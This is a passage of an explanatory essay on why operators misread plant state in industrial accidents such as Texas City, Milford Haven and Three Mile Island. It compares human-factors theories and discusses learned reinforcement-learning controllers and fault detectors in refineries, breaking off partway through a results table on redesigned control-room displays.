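Alarm logs show how much information reaches operators, but not why operators misread the state of the plant. Psychologists and sociologists have offered several explanations, some prompted by the Three Mile Island accident. They disagree about the cause, and therefore about what a plant should change.

### Automation and lost practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a plant can make the operator's job harder. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as they can and leave operators the tasks that the designers don't know how to automate. In a process plant, steady running and shutdown may be automatic while start-up and upsets remain manual. Operators also have to watch the automatic equipment and take over if it fails.

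Taking over from automatic control requires manual skill, which fades without use. Experienced operators can move a process smoothly to a new target with few adjustments, while beginners make it swing above and below the target. After a long period of only monitoring, an operator may perform like a beginner and then can't easily tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy adjustment.

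Automation also makes it harder for operators to diagnose faults. People recall knowledge well only if they use it often, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace practice. Operators also need a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. On manually controlled plants, they might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from automatic control has no time to do this.

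Experiments on vigilance have found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour, so telling operators to watch more carefully does not solve the problem. Automatic alarms therefore have to monitor the process, and someone has to notice when an alarm has failed. Making operators log the readings doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

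If Bainbridge is right, mistakes should cluster during start-ups and upsets, and the most reliable plants should need the most training. Her argument also implies that reducing alarms has a drawback, because operators get practice in thinking about the process when they deal with alarms.

Seven of the eight accidents happened outside steady operation. The exception was Buncefield, which happened during the routine filling of a tank. This pattern fits the theory that automation erodes operators' skills, but start-ups and upsets are more dangerous in any plant, automated or not. The investigations offer little evidence that operators had lost skills they once had. At Three Mile Island, the crew applied a rule they had practised on a simulator, and more of that practice would probably have reinforced the mistake. Bainbridge foresaw this difficulty. She wanted training to teach general strategies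 because nobody can simulate unknown faults, and she found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, extend her argument to training and written procedures. Procedures describe the work as their writers imagine it, so operators have to adapt them to the real work. Companies treat this adaptability as a fault to remove, although the system depends on it. One of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose manufacturer insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no extra training. In two fatal accidents, software that the pilots did not know about forced the nose down.

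### Silent compensation

Bainbridge also noted that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure, much as a well-tuned control loop hides a slow rise in inflow. Suppose such a loop holds a tank at 50 per cent. The outlet valve passes 100 cubic metres an hour when fully open, and proportionately less when partly closed. The inflow starts at 60 cubic metres an hour and grows steadily by 5 every hour. For eight hours the level stays at 50 per cent while the valve opens from 60 to 100 per cent. In the four hours after that, the tank gains:

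½ × 5 × 4² = 40 m³

If the floor area is 20 square metres, the level rises by 2 metres. A valve-position alarm set at 90 per cent would sound two hours before the level began to move.

In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman accepted that operators of automated systems lose touch with them, but blamed poor feedback rather than automation itself. He noted that aircraft accident rates had fallen as automation spread.

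His evidence came from three flights. In 1985 the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot corrected for the uneven thrust until it reached its limit, and the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before it recovered. On another flight, fuel leaked from one wing, and the autopilot kept the aircraft level by turning the control wheel. Any of the three crew members could have seen the wheel turn, but nobody noticed until the second officer questioned a fuel reading. In an informal re-enactment in a NASA simulator, the second officer missed the wheel again, although he had read the report of the incident.

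The remaining flight involved no automation. A captain became incapacitated, and may have died, while landing a commuter aircraft on Cape Cod in 1979. The first officer didn't realize it because this captain rarely answered callouts.

Norman then imagined a captain who hands control to a first officer instead of an autopilot. As the engine weakened, a human pilot would probably remark, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". Norman concluded that automation was capable enough for routine work, but not to handle every abnormality or comment on what it was doing. He wanted designers to make it either less or more intelligent. A programmer could easily write a warning for one known problem, but in 1989 nobody knew how to write one for problems in general.

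Milford Haven fits this explanation well. By 9:40 a.m. the control system was signalling valve B to open fully, yet the debutaniser stayed full. The system had both values, and a message reporting them together would have pointed operators to the valve more than three and a half hours before the explosion. At Grangemouth and Buncefield, however, the instruments operators trusted gave false readings. Software that bases its messages on a false level reading will mislead operators further unless it also checks that reading against other measurements.

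### Situation awareness and fixation

Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is going on and what will happen next. In *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), Mica Endsley started from the limits of attention and working memory, which restrict how much anyone can take in at once. Mental models and goals help people work within these limits by indicating which readings matter, but a wrong model directs attention to the wrong readings.

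Endsley's theory predicts more errors when workload is high and when displays scatter related values, as they did at Texas City and Milford Haven. It does not by itself explain why a mistaken picture survives for hours after contrary evidence appears. In 1990 the psychologists Véronique De Keyser and David Woods described this failure to revise a diagnosis as fixation, and distinguished three patterns:

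- In "everything but that", people try one idea after another but never the right one. The Milford Haven operators vented, drained and tried to restart equipment without suspecting the valve.
- In "this and nothing else", people cling to one explanation. The crew at Three Mile Island went on believing that the cooling system had too much water.
- In "everything is OK", people don't react to signs of trouble. The Texas City board operator took the falling level as normal.

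The evidence is mixed on whether newcomers, who have no diagnosis to defend, find the fault more easily. According to one operator's testimony, a supervisor arriving for the next shift at Three Mile Island suggested closing the block valve. But George Kunder, who had arrived more than an hour and a half before the supervisor, was only puzzled, and at Toledo the night shift started without fully knowing which valves were open.

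Persistence is also reasonable up to a point. Suppose an operator considers it 99 times as likely that a valve is open as that it is stuck shut. A nearby meter indicates flow, which is ten times as likely if the valve is open. The vessel upstream is overfull and the one downstream is empty, and each sign is 20 times as likely if the valve is stuck. If the signs are independent, the odds in favour of an open valve are:

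99 × 10 ÷ 20 ÷ 20 = 2.5

The operator should still think the valve is probably open. One more sign as strong as the last two would make the odds eight to one that it is closed. (All the figures are invented.) An investigator who calls a belief a fixation should show that the operator held it after the evidence would have changed a sensible person's mind.

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, raised a more basic objection. They argued that some popular terms in their field replace one label with another instead of breaking a problem into things researchers can measure, that such terms can't be falsified, and that people apply them far too widely. For example, it would be circular to say that the operator at Texas City didn't realize the tower was full because he had lost situation awareness, if the evidence that he had lost it is that he didn't realize the tower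 was full.

Dekker and Hollnagel would rather study what operators do than infer uncertain states of mind. Their main example of such a state was complacency, the idea that people stop checking a machine because it usually works. Looking back on his own article, Norman later used complacency to explain why automation is most dangerous when a task is mostly but not fully automated.

Endsley replied in 2015 that the criticisms rested on misunderstandings of her model. She had distinguished from the start between situation awareness, a state of knowledge, and the processes that produce it. Human Factors 101's *Situation awareness* quotes the passage. Researchers can also measure that state without knowing how events turn out. They stop a simulator without warning, hide the screens, ask operators about the plant and compare their answers with the true values.

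Measuring situation awareness in simulators answers the charge that the concept is circular. No such measurement exists after a real accident, so the phrase "lost situation awareness" adds nothing to an investigation report unless the report also explains which reading misled the operator and why.

Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, supported Endsley but stressed that knowing what is happening differs from choosing what to do. The Davis-Besse crew, for example, hesitated to restart the injection even after they understood the high level.

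### Normal accidents

Charles Perrow had never thought about industrial accidents until a government commission asked him to help investigate Three Mile Island, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*. Perrow argued in *Normal accident at three Mile Island* (1981), and then in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984), that the plant's structure made such an accident inevitable.

Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents relies on two properties of a system. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot readily see or understand. Tight coupling means that one event follows another quickly, leaving operators little time to think. In a complex system, several small failures can combine into a situation that nobody has considered. If the system is also tightly coupled, the damage spreads before operators can work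 out what is happening.

A plant with 100 parts that can fail has 4,950 possible pairs of failures and 161,700 possible groups of three. Most of these combinations are harmless, but no designer can study them all, and each added safety device creates more. This is why Perrow considered the new training and improved equipment after Three Mile Island useful but minor.

Perrow's theory also predicts that any such plant will be hard to organize. Operators need freedom to respond to unexpected interactions, but tight coupling requires central control, because an action in one part quickly affects the others. A *Book Review* of *Normal Accidents* on Ohio University's website describes these requirements as not easily reconciled.

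Perrow's strongest example of a normal accident is Three Mile Island, where the leak produced a combination of readings that the crew had never seen in training. But *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (Hopkins, 2001) attributes the accident to management failures, particularly in passing on information. The warnings written after the Davis-Besse incident support this explanation, because they never reached the operators.

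Tight coupling fits the other accidents rather badly. At Buncefield, the operators had about two and a half hours to discover the stuck gauge, and at Milford Haven they had more than four hours to suspect the valve. Monaca is a better example of tight coupling because the gas exploded about six minutes after the mistaken command.

Research on high-reliability organizations challenges the claim that such accidents are inevitable. In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, all of which ran complex, fast-moving operations with few serious accidents. These organizations trained constantly, reported small errors, and had people check each other's work. They dealt with Perrow's dilemma about control by following the hierarchy in routine work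 but passing authority to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank, when something went wrong.

By that standard, several of the accident plants were poorly organized. Nobody reported the earlier surge of gas at Grangemouth to managers, and the managers who came to help at Milford Haven worked on immediate tasks instead of keeping an overview.

The high-reliability research has a weakness that mirrors the one in accident reports, because it studied organizations chosen for their good records and so could not show whether others with the same habits had accidents anyway. A good record also doesn't disprove Perrow's theory, since he expected accidents to be rare. *High-reliability organizations*, a post from the Understanding Society blog, quotes his verdict on Three Mile Island: "The system caused the accident, not the operators". The high-reliability researchers could accept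 that verdict and still argue, against Perrow, that a better organization would have been enough to prevent the accident.

### Faults that operators inherit

In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason distinguished active failures, such as opening the wrong valve, from latent failures, which lie unnoticed in a system until something exposes them. He attributed latent failures to designers, maintenance staff and managers, who often create them years before an accident. Operators, he wrote, inherit these defects and add only the "final garnish" (quoted in Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation*, 2020).

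Reason's account predicts that several protections will fail together more often than chance suggests, because the same budget and the same managers affect all of them. Suppose a vessel has three devices that indicate its level, and each is broken 5 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, all three are broken together with a probability of:

0.05³ = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000

Now suppose that nine plants in ten maintain their devices perfectly, while at the tenth each device is broken half the time. The average is still 5 per cent, but the probability that all three are broken is:

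0.1 × 0.5³ = 0.0125, or 1 in 80

Neglect at a few plants has made the triple failure a hundred times as likely. (These figures are invented too.)

Texas City resembled the tenth plant. The level transmitter was badly calibrated, the separate high-level alarm did not sound, and dirt on the sight glass kept outside operators from checking the level. Human Factors 101's *BP Texas City* notes that the CSB report used Reason's term when it attributed the operators' actions partly to "numerous latent conditions".

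The sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2008), in *Failure to learn*, traced such conditions to the company. He advised looking at what an organization centralizes to see what it considers important. According to Engineers Ireland's *Texas City refinery explosion*, he argued that BP's priority was cutting costs. Managers at the refinery met their yearly commercial targets by saving on maintenance, operator training and staff, especially supervisors, so the company's structure rewarded them for letting the plant deteriorate. There had been many earlier warnings at the refinery and elsewhere in BP, according to Human Factors 101's *People can forget to be afraid* (2023).

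Hopkins had made a similar argument about the 1998 explosion at Longford, Australia, which Esso blamed on its operators. According to Understanding Society's *Safety and accident analysis* (2019), he replied that the larger causes were in areas such as training, operating plans and hazard analysis.

Organizational accounts fit all eight accidents to some degree, from the disconnected trip at Grangemouth to the missing engineered protections at Monaca. This is partly because an investigator who looks for overdue repairs and a recent budget cut will find them at almost any large company. The accounts are also vague about what operators will come to believe. A smaller maintenance budget makes a bad transmitter more likely, but it does not explain why an operator trusts its readings.

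### Where the theories disagree

Each theory would have recommended something different for the tower at Texas City before the explosion.

| Theory | Main change | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bainbridge | Regular practice in start-ups and diagnosis | The real fault differs from those practised |
| Norman | Software that reports when inflow and outflow disagree | A flow meter is wrong |
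| Endsley | One display with all the flows and levels | The operator misinterprets a correct display |
| Perrow | A simpler process with more time to respond | The redesign is too expensive, or adds new interactions |
| Reason and Hopkins | Repairs before start-up, and managers answerable for them | A fault that nobody has noticed |

Bainbridge's explanation has trouble with this accident, because the board operator was controlling the tower's outlet by hand. He had not lost touch with the process by watching a machine run it. More automation might even have helped. With a target of 50 per cent and the simple rule used earlier to illustrate a control loop, the false reading of 78 per cent would have given a valve opening of:

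40 + 2 × (78 − 50) = 96 per cent

The outlet would have been almost fully open even though the transmitter was wrong. But the crew did not want the level at 50 per cent; UKOPA (2025), a British association of pipeline operators, notes that they deliberately filled the tower above its normal level to make the start-up easier. Bainbridge's point that designers leave operators the awkward tasks, such as start-up, still applies.

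Perrow's theory also fits poorly. Understanding Society's *Sources of technology failure* (2023) classifies Texas City as a system failure and cites his idea of tight coupling, which leaves operators very little time to diagnose a problem. The Texas City crew had three hours, and the process was simple, with much more liquid entering the tower than leaving it. Technicians could have recalibrated the transmitter, repaired the switch and cleaned the glass, and people at the refinery knew about several of the defects. The organizational account best explains why so many safeguards were out of order at once. The operator's belief in the reading also has to be explained by his experience that the level dropped as the tower heated up, and by a display that showed inflow and outflow separately.

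The theories also lead to opposite advice about rules. Hopkins argued in a 2010 working paper, summarized in Future Media Training's *Professor Andrew Hopkins' Working Papers*, that companies should turn risk management into compliance with definite rules, and used Texas City and Buncefield as examples. Hollnagel and Dekker reply in effect that breaking a rule can be safer than following it in a situation its writers never imagined.

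Three Mile Island supports both positions. The operators made the accident worse by ignoring the rule about the hot drain pipe and by following the rule against letting the pressurizer fill. The first rule called for closing the block valve, an easy, reversible step that required no diagnosis. They followed the second by cutting the injection, which was safe only if they were right about how much water was in the system.

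## Learned controllers in working plants

Engineers wrote the control rules in the plants that these theories describe. Some refineries and chemical plants now use learned controllers, in which software derived the rules by fitting them to data or by trial and error in simulation. Learned controllers use the same measurements as other controllers, but it is harder to find out why one of them moved a valve.

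### What an engineer can inspect

A simple feedback loop is easy to check. The example used earlier, valve opening = 40 + 2 × (measured level − 50), contains three numbers, so anyone can work out what the valve will do at a given reading. Most real loops are PID (proportional, integral and derivative) controllers, and the two time-dependent terms add only a few more numbers.

Model predictive control (MPC) can coordinate many valves. It contains an explicit model, a set of equations for how each measurement responds to each valve. At every step the software predicts the results of different sequences of valve moves and chooses the best sequence. It makes only the first move, then repeats the calculation with new readings. For a single tank, the calculation might be:

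minimize the sum over future steps of (predicted level − target)² + w × (valve move)²

subject to: valve opening between 0 and 100 per cent, predicted level below 8 metres

The weight w penalises abrupt moves. Suppose a tank has a floor area of 20 square metres and holds 5 metres of liquid, with 100 cubic metres an hour flowing in and 60 flowing out. The model predicts that the level will rise 2 metres an hour and would reach the 8-metre limit in an hour and a half, so the software starts opening the outlet. An engineer can look up the predicted level and the limit to see why.

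Refineries usually call this kind of system advanced process control (APC). Travis Legrande of the refiner Big West Oil and Mitchell McCloud of the software company Imubit wrote in the trade magazine PTQ (2025) that the industry accepts traditional models, which are typically linear, because they are easy to explain.

A learned controller is often a neural network. A small one might take 20 readings, pass them through two layers of 64 units each, and set two valves. It has:

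(20 × 64 + 64) + (64 × 64 + 64) + (64 × 2 + 2) = 5,634 parameters

An engineer can print all 5,634 of the controller's parameters, but none of them stands for a density, a pipe size or a level limit. Such a controller is opaque, meaning that the people who supervise it can't tell from its parameters why it took an action. They can test it by entering readings and recording the valve moves. But even if each of the 20 readings could take only ten values, there would be 10²⁰ combinations, so tests can cover only a tiny fraction.

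Plants often run on recipes, such as raising a temperature steadily until some condition is met and then holding it. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) explores a compromise in which software learns only the settings of such a recipe, so an engineer can still read the result.

### How a controller learns

Imitation learning starts from records of what operators did. Software adjusts the controller's parameters to minimize:

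the sum over recorded moments of (controller's valve opening − operator's valve opening)²

A controller trained on plant records reproduces the operators' habits, good and bad, without some of the information they had. If an operator opened a valve because a colleague called on the radio, the records contain the valve move but not the call. And if operators kept a level between 45 and 55 per cent for years, the records contain no example of what to do at 90 per cent.

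Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples to copy. Engineers define a reward, a number that scores how well the plant is running, and the controller learns by trial and error to maximize the expected value of:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is slightly less than 1, so later rewards count for less. For a distillation column, the reward might subtract points for steam use and for any gap between the liquid level and its target, and many more points for a product that fails its specification.

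The discount factor γ matters for accidents that develop slowly. If γ is 0.99 and each step lasts a minute, a penalty one hour ahead counts for 0.99⁶⁰, or 55 per cent, of its full value, and a penalty five hours ahead counts for 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5 per cent. Unless the penalty for an overflow is very large, it will have little effect on the controller's actions hours beforehand.

These controllers make many bad moves as they learn by trial and error, so engineers normally train them in a simulator instead of the plant. Legrande and McCloud report that Big West's controllers go through hundreds of thousands of simulations. If each simulation covered one day, 200,000 of them would take 548 years in the real refinery.

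The simulator at Big West is itself a neural network, which Imubit fitted to the refinery's historical data. The refinery first had to change how it stored data, because compression had removed details that the software needed. The article also warns that the model can't learn how the plant responds to a change in a target if operators hardly ever changed that target.

Engineers can also combine imitation and reinforcement learning to derive a controller from process data, as in work cited in the *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025).

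All these controllers act on measurements, which can differ from the true state of the plant. Researchers often describe reinforcement learning with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which the current state contains everything that affects what happens next, but a controller in a real plant doesn't receive that state. If the true level is 70 per cent and the transmitter reads 45, the controller's input is 45, however engineers trained it.

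Some inputs are estimated rather than measured directly. A soft sensor, or inferential, is software that estimates one quantity from others, such as a product's quality between laboratory tests. Big West uses one to estimate the flash point of diesel, the lowest temperature at which its vapour can ignite. The refinery used to keep the flash point 5 to 10°F above the required minimum, partly because it didn't trust the measurements. The estimate let it cut that margin by about 4 to 5°F, but the plant now depends more on the estimate, which a faulty thermometer could distort.

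### Controllers in service in late 2026

One of the best-described examples is at ENEOS Materials, a synthetic rubber maker in Yokkaichi, Japan. Operators there used to adjust two valves on a butadiene purification tower about every 15 minutes to keep the level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Neither PID loops nor advanced process control had solved the problem. A reinforcement learning controller from the control system supplier Yokogawa now adjusts the valves. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* is based on a talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. The account is the plant owner's, but Sakura gave the talk at a Yokogawa conference and Yokogawa sponsored the article.

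The team trained the controller in a simulator and retrained it if its behaviour was hard to explain. For the next six months it only recommended valve settings, and operators typed in the ones they accepted. On 17 January 2022 the controller took direct control and ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. At the old rate, operators would have adjusted the valves about 3,360 times in that time.

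Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the controller after a field test of almost a year. Sakura said the controller had used about 40 per cent less steam than manual control, through seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C, and had run for more than four years without problems related to the model. Fixed rules limit what it can do, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks still work. Operators can stop it and return to conventional control.

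ENEOS Corporation, an oil company in the same group, has used AI systems developed with the software company Preferred Networks at its Kawasaki refinery. One has run a butadiene extraction unit since January 2023 (Preferred Networks, 2023), and ENEOS announced in 2024 that another had begun running a crude oil distillation unit (ENEOS, 2024). The crude oil unit has 24 key operating factors to control and 930 sensors to monitor, according to ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, and the company says AI runs both units more stably and efficiently than people did. *Eneos and PFN commences world's first AI-based autonomous operation* (Indian Chemical News, 2024) reports that the system adjusts 13 valves on the crude oil unit at the same time.

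At Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia, several coordinated controllers run the equipment that removes acid gases from natural gas. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports that the controllers use the same Yokogawa algorithm as the tower in Yokkaichi. Aramco and Yokogawa introduced them in three phases and kept the plant's safety functions, according to Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power*. The companies reported that the plant used 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, but they were still evaluating the project in detail.

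Imubit's controllers usually work one level higher, sending targets to a plant's existing APC or DCS, which then moves the valves. Imubit's *Customers and results* claims more than 100 such controllers worldwide and over seven years of operation. It also calls Imubit's product the only commercial one to apply closed-loop reinforcement learning at scale. This seems to conflict with Yokogawa's projects, unless "at scale" excludes them.

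| Plant | Process | What the controller adjusts | In service |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS Materials, Yokkaichi | Butadiene purification | Two valves | Since January 2022 |
| ENEOS, Kawasaki | Crude oil distillation | 13 valves | Since January 2024 |
| Aramco, Fadhili | Acid gas removal | The unit's core process | Announced in October 2025 |
| Big West Oil, Utah | Debutaniser | Heat supplied at the bottom and temperature of the liquid returned to the top | Reported in 2025 |
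| MOL Group, Central Europe | Catalytic cracking | Targets for the existing control system | Presented in October 2026 |

Yokogawa has also made learned control a standard function of its CENTUM control system, on sale since 19 November 2026, according to its Japanese press release *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an AI-written news summary from Le Fil IA, reports that the function runs in the same hardware as ordinary control loops and that operators follow it on their usual screens, as they would a PID loop. This familiar display could make the function easier to use, but it could also lead operators to assume they can predict its next move as they can a PID loop's.

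Imubit says its screens show operators the controller's status, planned moves and predicted process response. Operators can change the controller's constraints, limit the size of its moves or switch it off. Imubit acknowledges that whether they switch it off depends on how much they trust it.

The word "autonomous" in a product announcement reveals little about what the software controls. For example, Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) could describe anything from advice on a screen to direct control of valves.

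None of the eight accidents described earlier involved a learned controller, so they offer no direct evidence of how such controllers fail. Even a perfect safety record so far would be weak evidence of safety. If 100 controllers had each run for seven years, they would have 700 years of operation between them. Suppose that the true rate of major accidents were one in 233 years. The chance of none in 700 years would still be:

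e^(−700/233) = 0.05, or 1 in 20

A refinery would consider one major accident in 233 years a terrible rate for a single unit, but 700 years of operation without one would only just rule out that rate by the usual statistical standard. Most of Imubit's controllers have probably run for less than seven years, so their combined operating time is less than 700 years.

### What a learned controller might have done at Texas City

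Any account of how learned controllers would have behaved at Texas City or Milford Haven is an inference.

At Texas City, the tower's level transmitter read 97 per cent at one stage of the start-up, and later 78 per cent while the tower overfilled. A learned controller trying to hold the indicated level at 50 per cent would have opened the outlet fully at 97 per cent, since the simple rule used earlier sets the valve almost fully open even at 78. This would probably have prevented the accident if the outlet could carry away as much liquid as was entering. The reading was wrong, but it was above the target, so the controller would have taken the right action. A false reading below the target would have led it to reduce the outflow instead.

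A controller that imitated earlier start-ups might have kept the outlet shut, because operators had a habit of running the level high. Suppose that the records covered ten start-ups, and that at a reading of 97 per cent the outlet was closed in nine of them and fully open in one. The valve opening that minimizes the squared error is the average of the ten:

(9 × 0 + 1 × 100) ÷ 10 = 10 per cent

The controller would have barely opened the valve. An engineer could have discovered this by testing the controller with a high reading, but not by looking through its parameters.

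The behaviour of a controller trained by reinforcement learning would have depended on its reward and its simulator. If the simulated transmitter always gave the correct level, the controller would not have been trained on a reading that fell as the tower filled. If the reward strongly favoured a quick start-up, the controller might have learned to fill the tower high, as the operators did.

All this assumes that the controller was switched on. The board operator was controlling the outlet by hand, and could probably have turned off a learned controller that interfered with the usual way of starting the unit.

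### What it might have done at Milford Haven

At Milford Haven, the debutaniser's outlet valve was stuck shut although the control system was signalling it to open. A simple loop, an MPC system and a learned controller would all have kept sending that signal because the vessel was too full, but none of them could have moved the valve.

An MPC system would at least have calculated a discrepancy between the predicted and measured levels. But MPC software commonly corrects for such differences by assuming an unmeasured disturbance. If the valve should have been passing 60 cubic metres an hour but was passing none, the software might have added an imaginary inflow of 60 cubic metres an hour to its model and continued to signal the valve to open.

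A learned controller that operated more equipment could have made the situation at Milford Haven worse. Big West's controller adjusts the heat supplied to the bottom of its debutaniser. A similar controller at Milford Haven might have responded to the high level by boiling more liquid off the top. The level would have risen more slowly, but more material would have gone into equipment that was already in difficulty.

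The best evidence of the stuck valve was downstream, where the naphtha splitter stayed empty for hours. A learned controller could have used this evidence only if its inputs included the splitter's level, and it would have been much more likely to use it well if engineers had simulated stuck valves during its training. Comparing the command signal with the nearby flow reading wouldn't have been enough, because that reading was false too.

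An engineer could have programmed the control system to make this comparison without machine learning, and to send a message if the signal to the valve stayed above 90 per cent for ten minutes while the splitter's level stayed below 5 per cent. A learned controller could run alongside such a check, but buying the controller doesn't guarantee that anyone will program the check.

### What opacity adds

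An ordinary control loop can hide a developing fault by compensating for it, and a controller that moves several valves may hide it for longer. Suppose a fault gradually requires 40 percentage points more valve opening. A single valve that starts at 60 per cent would set off an alarm at 90 on its way to 100. If a controller spreads the correction over four valves with equal effects, each moves only from 60 to 70 per cent and no alarm sounds.

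MPC can spread a correction in the same way, but engineers can use its model to calculate where the valves should be. With a learned controller, they need a separate model or have to compare the valve positions with those on earlier days. Earlier positions are a poor guide if the feed, the weather or the controller has changed.

Imubit's *AI Process Optimization* claims that reinforcement learning gives the company's controller a "human-like intuition" that makes up for gaps in the process model. Such compensation is useful if the model was slightly wrong from the start. But if the model was right and the plant has changed, for instance because a heat exchanger is becoming blocked, the mismatch is a warning that someone should see.

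Compensating for a fault can also reduce problems when people know about the fault. At one refinery, three similar distillation towers were fouled to different degrees. Imubit's controller divided the load among them according to their condition, and the company reports less downtime and lower steam use.

Retraining creates a different problem because operators learn from experience what a controller usually does. When an engineer changes the 2 in the example rule to a 3, anyone can calculate the effect at every reading, but retraining a neural network may change all of its parameters at once. The new version can perform better on average and still respond differently in a situation that operators thought they understood.

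The Yokkaichi tower got a new version of its controller in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, staff later said that they were building another and could go straight back to the current version if the new one didn't work. An article in PTQ's *Catalysis 2026 Issue* (2026) promotes AI optimization that "continuously learns". At Big West, however, the working controller is isolated from the training system, so training doesn't immediately change what happens in the refinery.

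Operators also find it hard to judge a surprising valve move without knowing the reason for it. Staff at Yokkaichi said the controller sometimes made moves "that humans would never think of". During the 35-day trial, operators telephoned several times to ask whether they could stop it. A human colleague could have explained that the tower was cooling or that a reading looked wrong, and the operators could then have checked that.

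Suppose that operators see one surprising move a day, and that one in 500 is due to a faulty instrument. On average they will see 499 harmless surprises for every dangerous one. If they stop the controller each time, they lose most of its benefit. If they learn to leave it alone, they will probably leave it alone on the day when the instrument is faulty. (The figures are invented.)

Displaying the controller's predictions can help operators, even without explanations. If the controller predicts that a level will fall from 60 to 50 per cent in 20 minutes and the level rises instead, operators know something is wrong. This would have been useful at Milford Haven. At Texas City, though, a model trained on earlier start-ups might have predicted that the reading would fall as the tower heated up. Because the reading did fall, this prediction would have made the operators more confident in a false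 level.

Conventional control can also be too complicated for operators to follow. During an upset, they have little chance of working through the equations of an MPC system with dozens of valves and measurements. But an engineer can do it afterwards, and can find and correct the equation or limit that caused a bad move. With a neural network, the usual remedy is to change the training data, the reward or the simulator, then retrain the network and test it.

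### Learned models as fault detectors

The same techniques can also find faults that people overlook. A model can learn from past data to predict each reading from the others. During operation, software compares every prediction with the actual reading:

residual = measured value − predicted value

A large residual suggests an instrument has failed or the process has changed. Unlike an ordinary alarm, this method can catch a reading that is within its limits but doesn't fit the plant's other readings. Software can also compare thousands of readings every minute, which no board operator could do.

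Several companies sell such systems. In September 2026 ControlRooms, a company in Texas, announced one that learns normal relationships among thousands of process variables. The company claims the system detects anomalies before conventional alarms go off, according to Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*. The claim comes from a vendor's product announcement, but it is plausible because many faults disturb the relationship between readings before any single reading reaches its alarm limit.

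At Milford Haven, the command signal to a valve stayed fully open for hours while the vessel upstream was full and the vessel downstream was empty. This combination is very unusual, and a fault detector that monitored all three conditions could have reported the contradiction while the operators were busy with alarms.

At Texas City, a learned model could have treated the falling level reading as normal if its training data included earlier start-ups in which the reading also fell while the tower was too full. A mass balance wouldn't have had that weakness, because it relies on the conservation of matter rather than on past data. At Buncefield, a detector would have needed good data on the flow into the tank, which the supervisors didn't have.

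Even a correct warning may not lead operators to a diagnosis. At Three Mile Island, a fault detector could have reported the unusual combination of high water level and low pressure, perhaps before George Kunder noticed it, but the crew didn't realize from his observation that the relief valve was open.

False alarms are another limitation. Suppose that software checks each of the 930 sensors on the Kawasaki crude oil unit once a minute and raises a false alarm in only one check out of 100,000:

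930 × 1,440 ÷ 100,000 = 13 false alarms a day

About 13 false warnings a day is a small number compared with many existing alarm systems. But if real instrument faults occur once a month, operators would see about 400 false warnings for each true one. Engineers can require a discrepancy to last several minutes before the software reports it, which removes many false warnings but delays the true ones.

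Learned models can also help operators practise. Big West uses its simulators to train operators on changes in feed rate, cooling problems and other upsets. This partly answers Bainbridge's concern that people lose skills when machines do the routine work. But the simulators are reliable only for conditions similar to those in their data, and a refinery's records contain few severe accidents. If a learned simulator predicted the plant's response wrongly, as the simulator at Three Mile Island's supplier did, the controller and the operators who are supposed to correct it could both learn the same mistake.

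## Experiments with operators in simulated control rooms

In a simulator, researchers choose the fault, know the true state of the plant, and can count how many operators find the fault and how many miss it. Accident reports and alarm logs can't provide that count. Researchers have used simulators to test new displays, fewer alarms, more automation and advice from software. The instruments seem to have worked correctly in most of these experiments, so the results are weaker evidence about accidents like Texas City and Milford Haven.

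### Redesigned displays

NOVA Chemicals had three ethylene plants at its site in Joffre, Alberta. In 2004 the two older plants still used conventional screens, while the third, which had started up in 2000, used displays based on research by the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium. *ASM Outperforms Traditional Interface* (Chemical Processing, 2006) reports a comparison of 21 volunteer operators, 10 from one of the older plants and 11 from the new one. Each worked on a simulator of their own plant with their usual screens, and plant experts chose matching faults from past incidents at the site.

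Both simulators had eight-screen consoles. On the conventional console, each screen held a single window. The redesigned console kept an overview of the operator's whole area on the four upper screens. Below it, the operator could see a process unit at two levels of detail side by side, and selecting any instrument immediately brought up a graph of its recent values. The designers used colour sparingly, to draw attention to abnormal conditions.

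Errington, DeMaere and Wade (2005), in *Supporting Key Console Operator Interactions through the Control System Interface*, reported large differences:

| Result | Conventional screens | Redesigned screens |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to deal with a fault | 18.1 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
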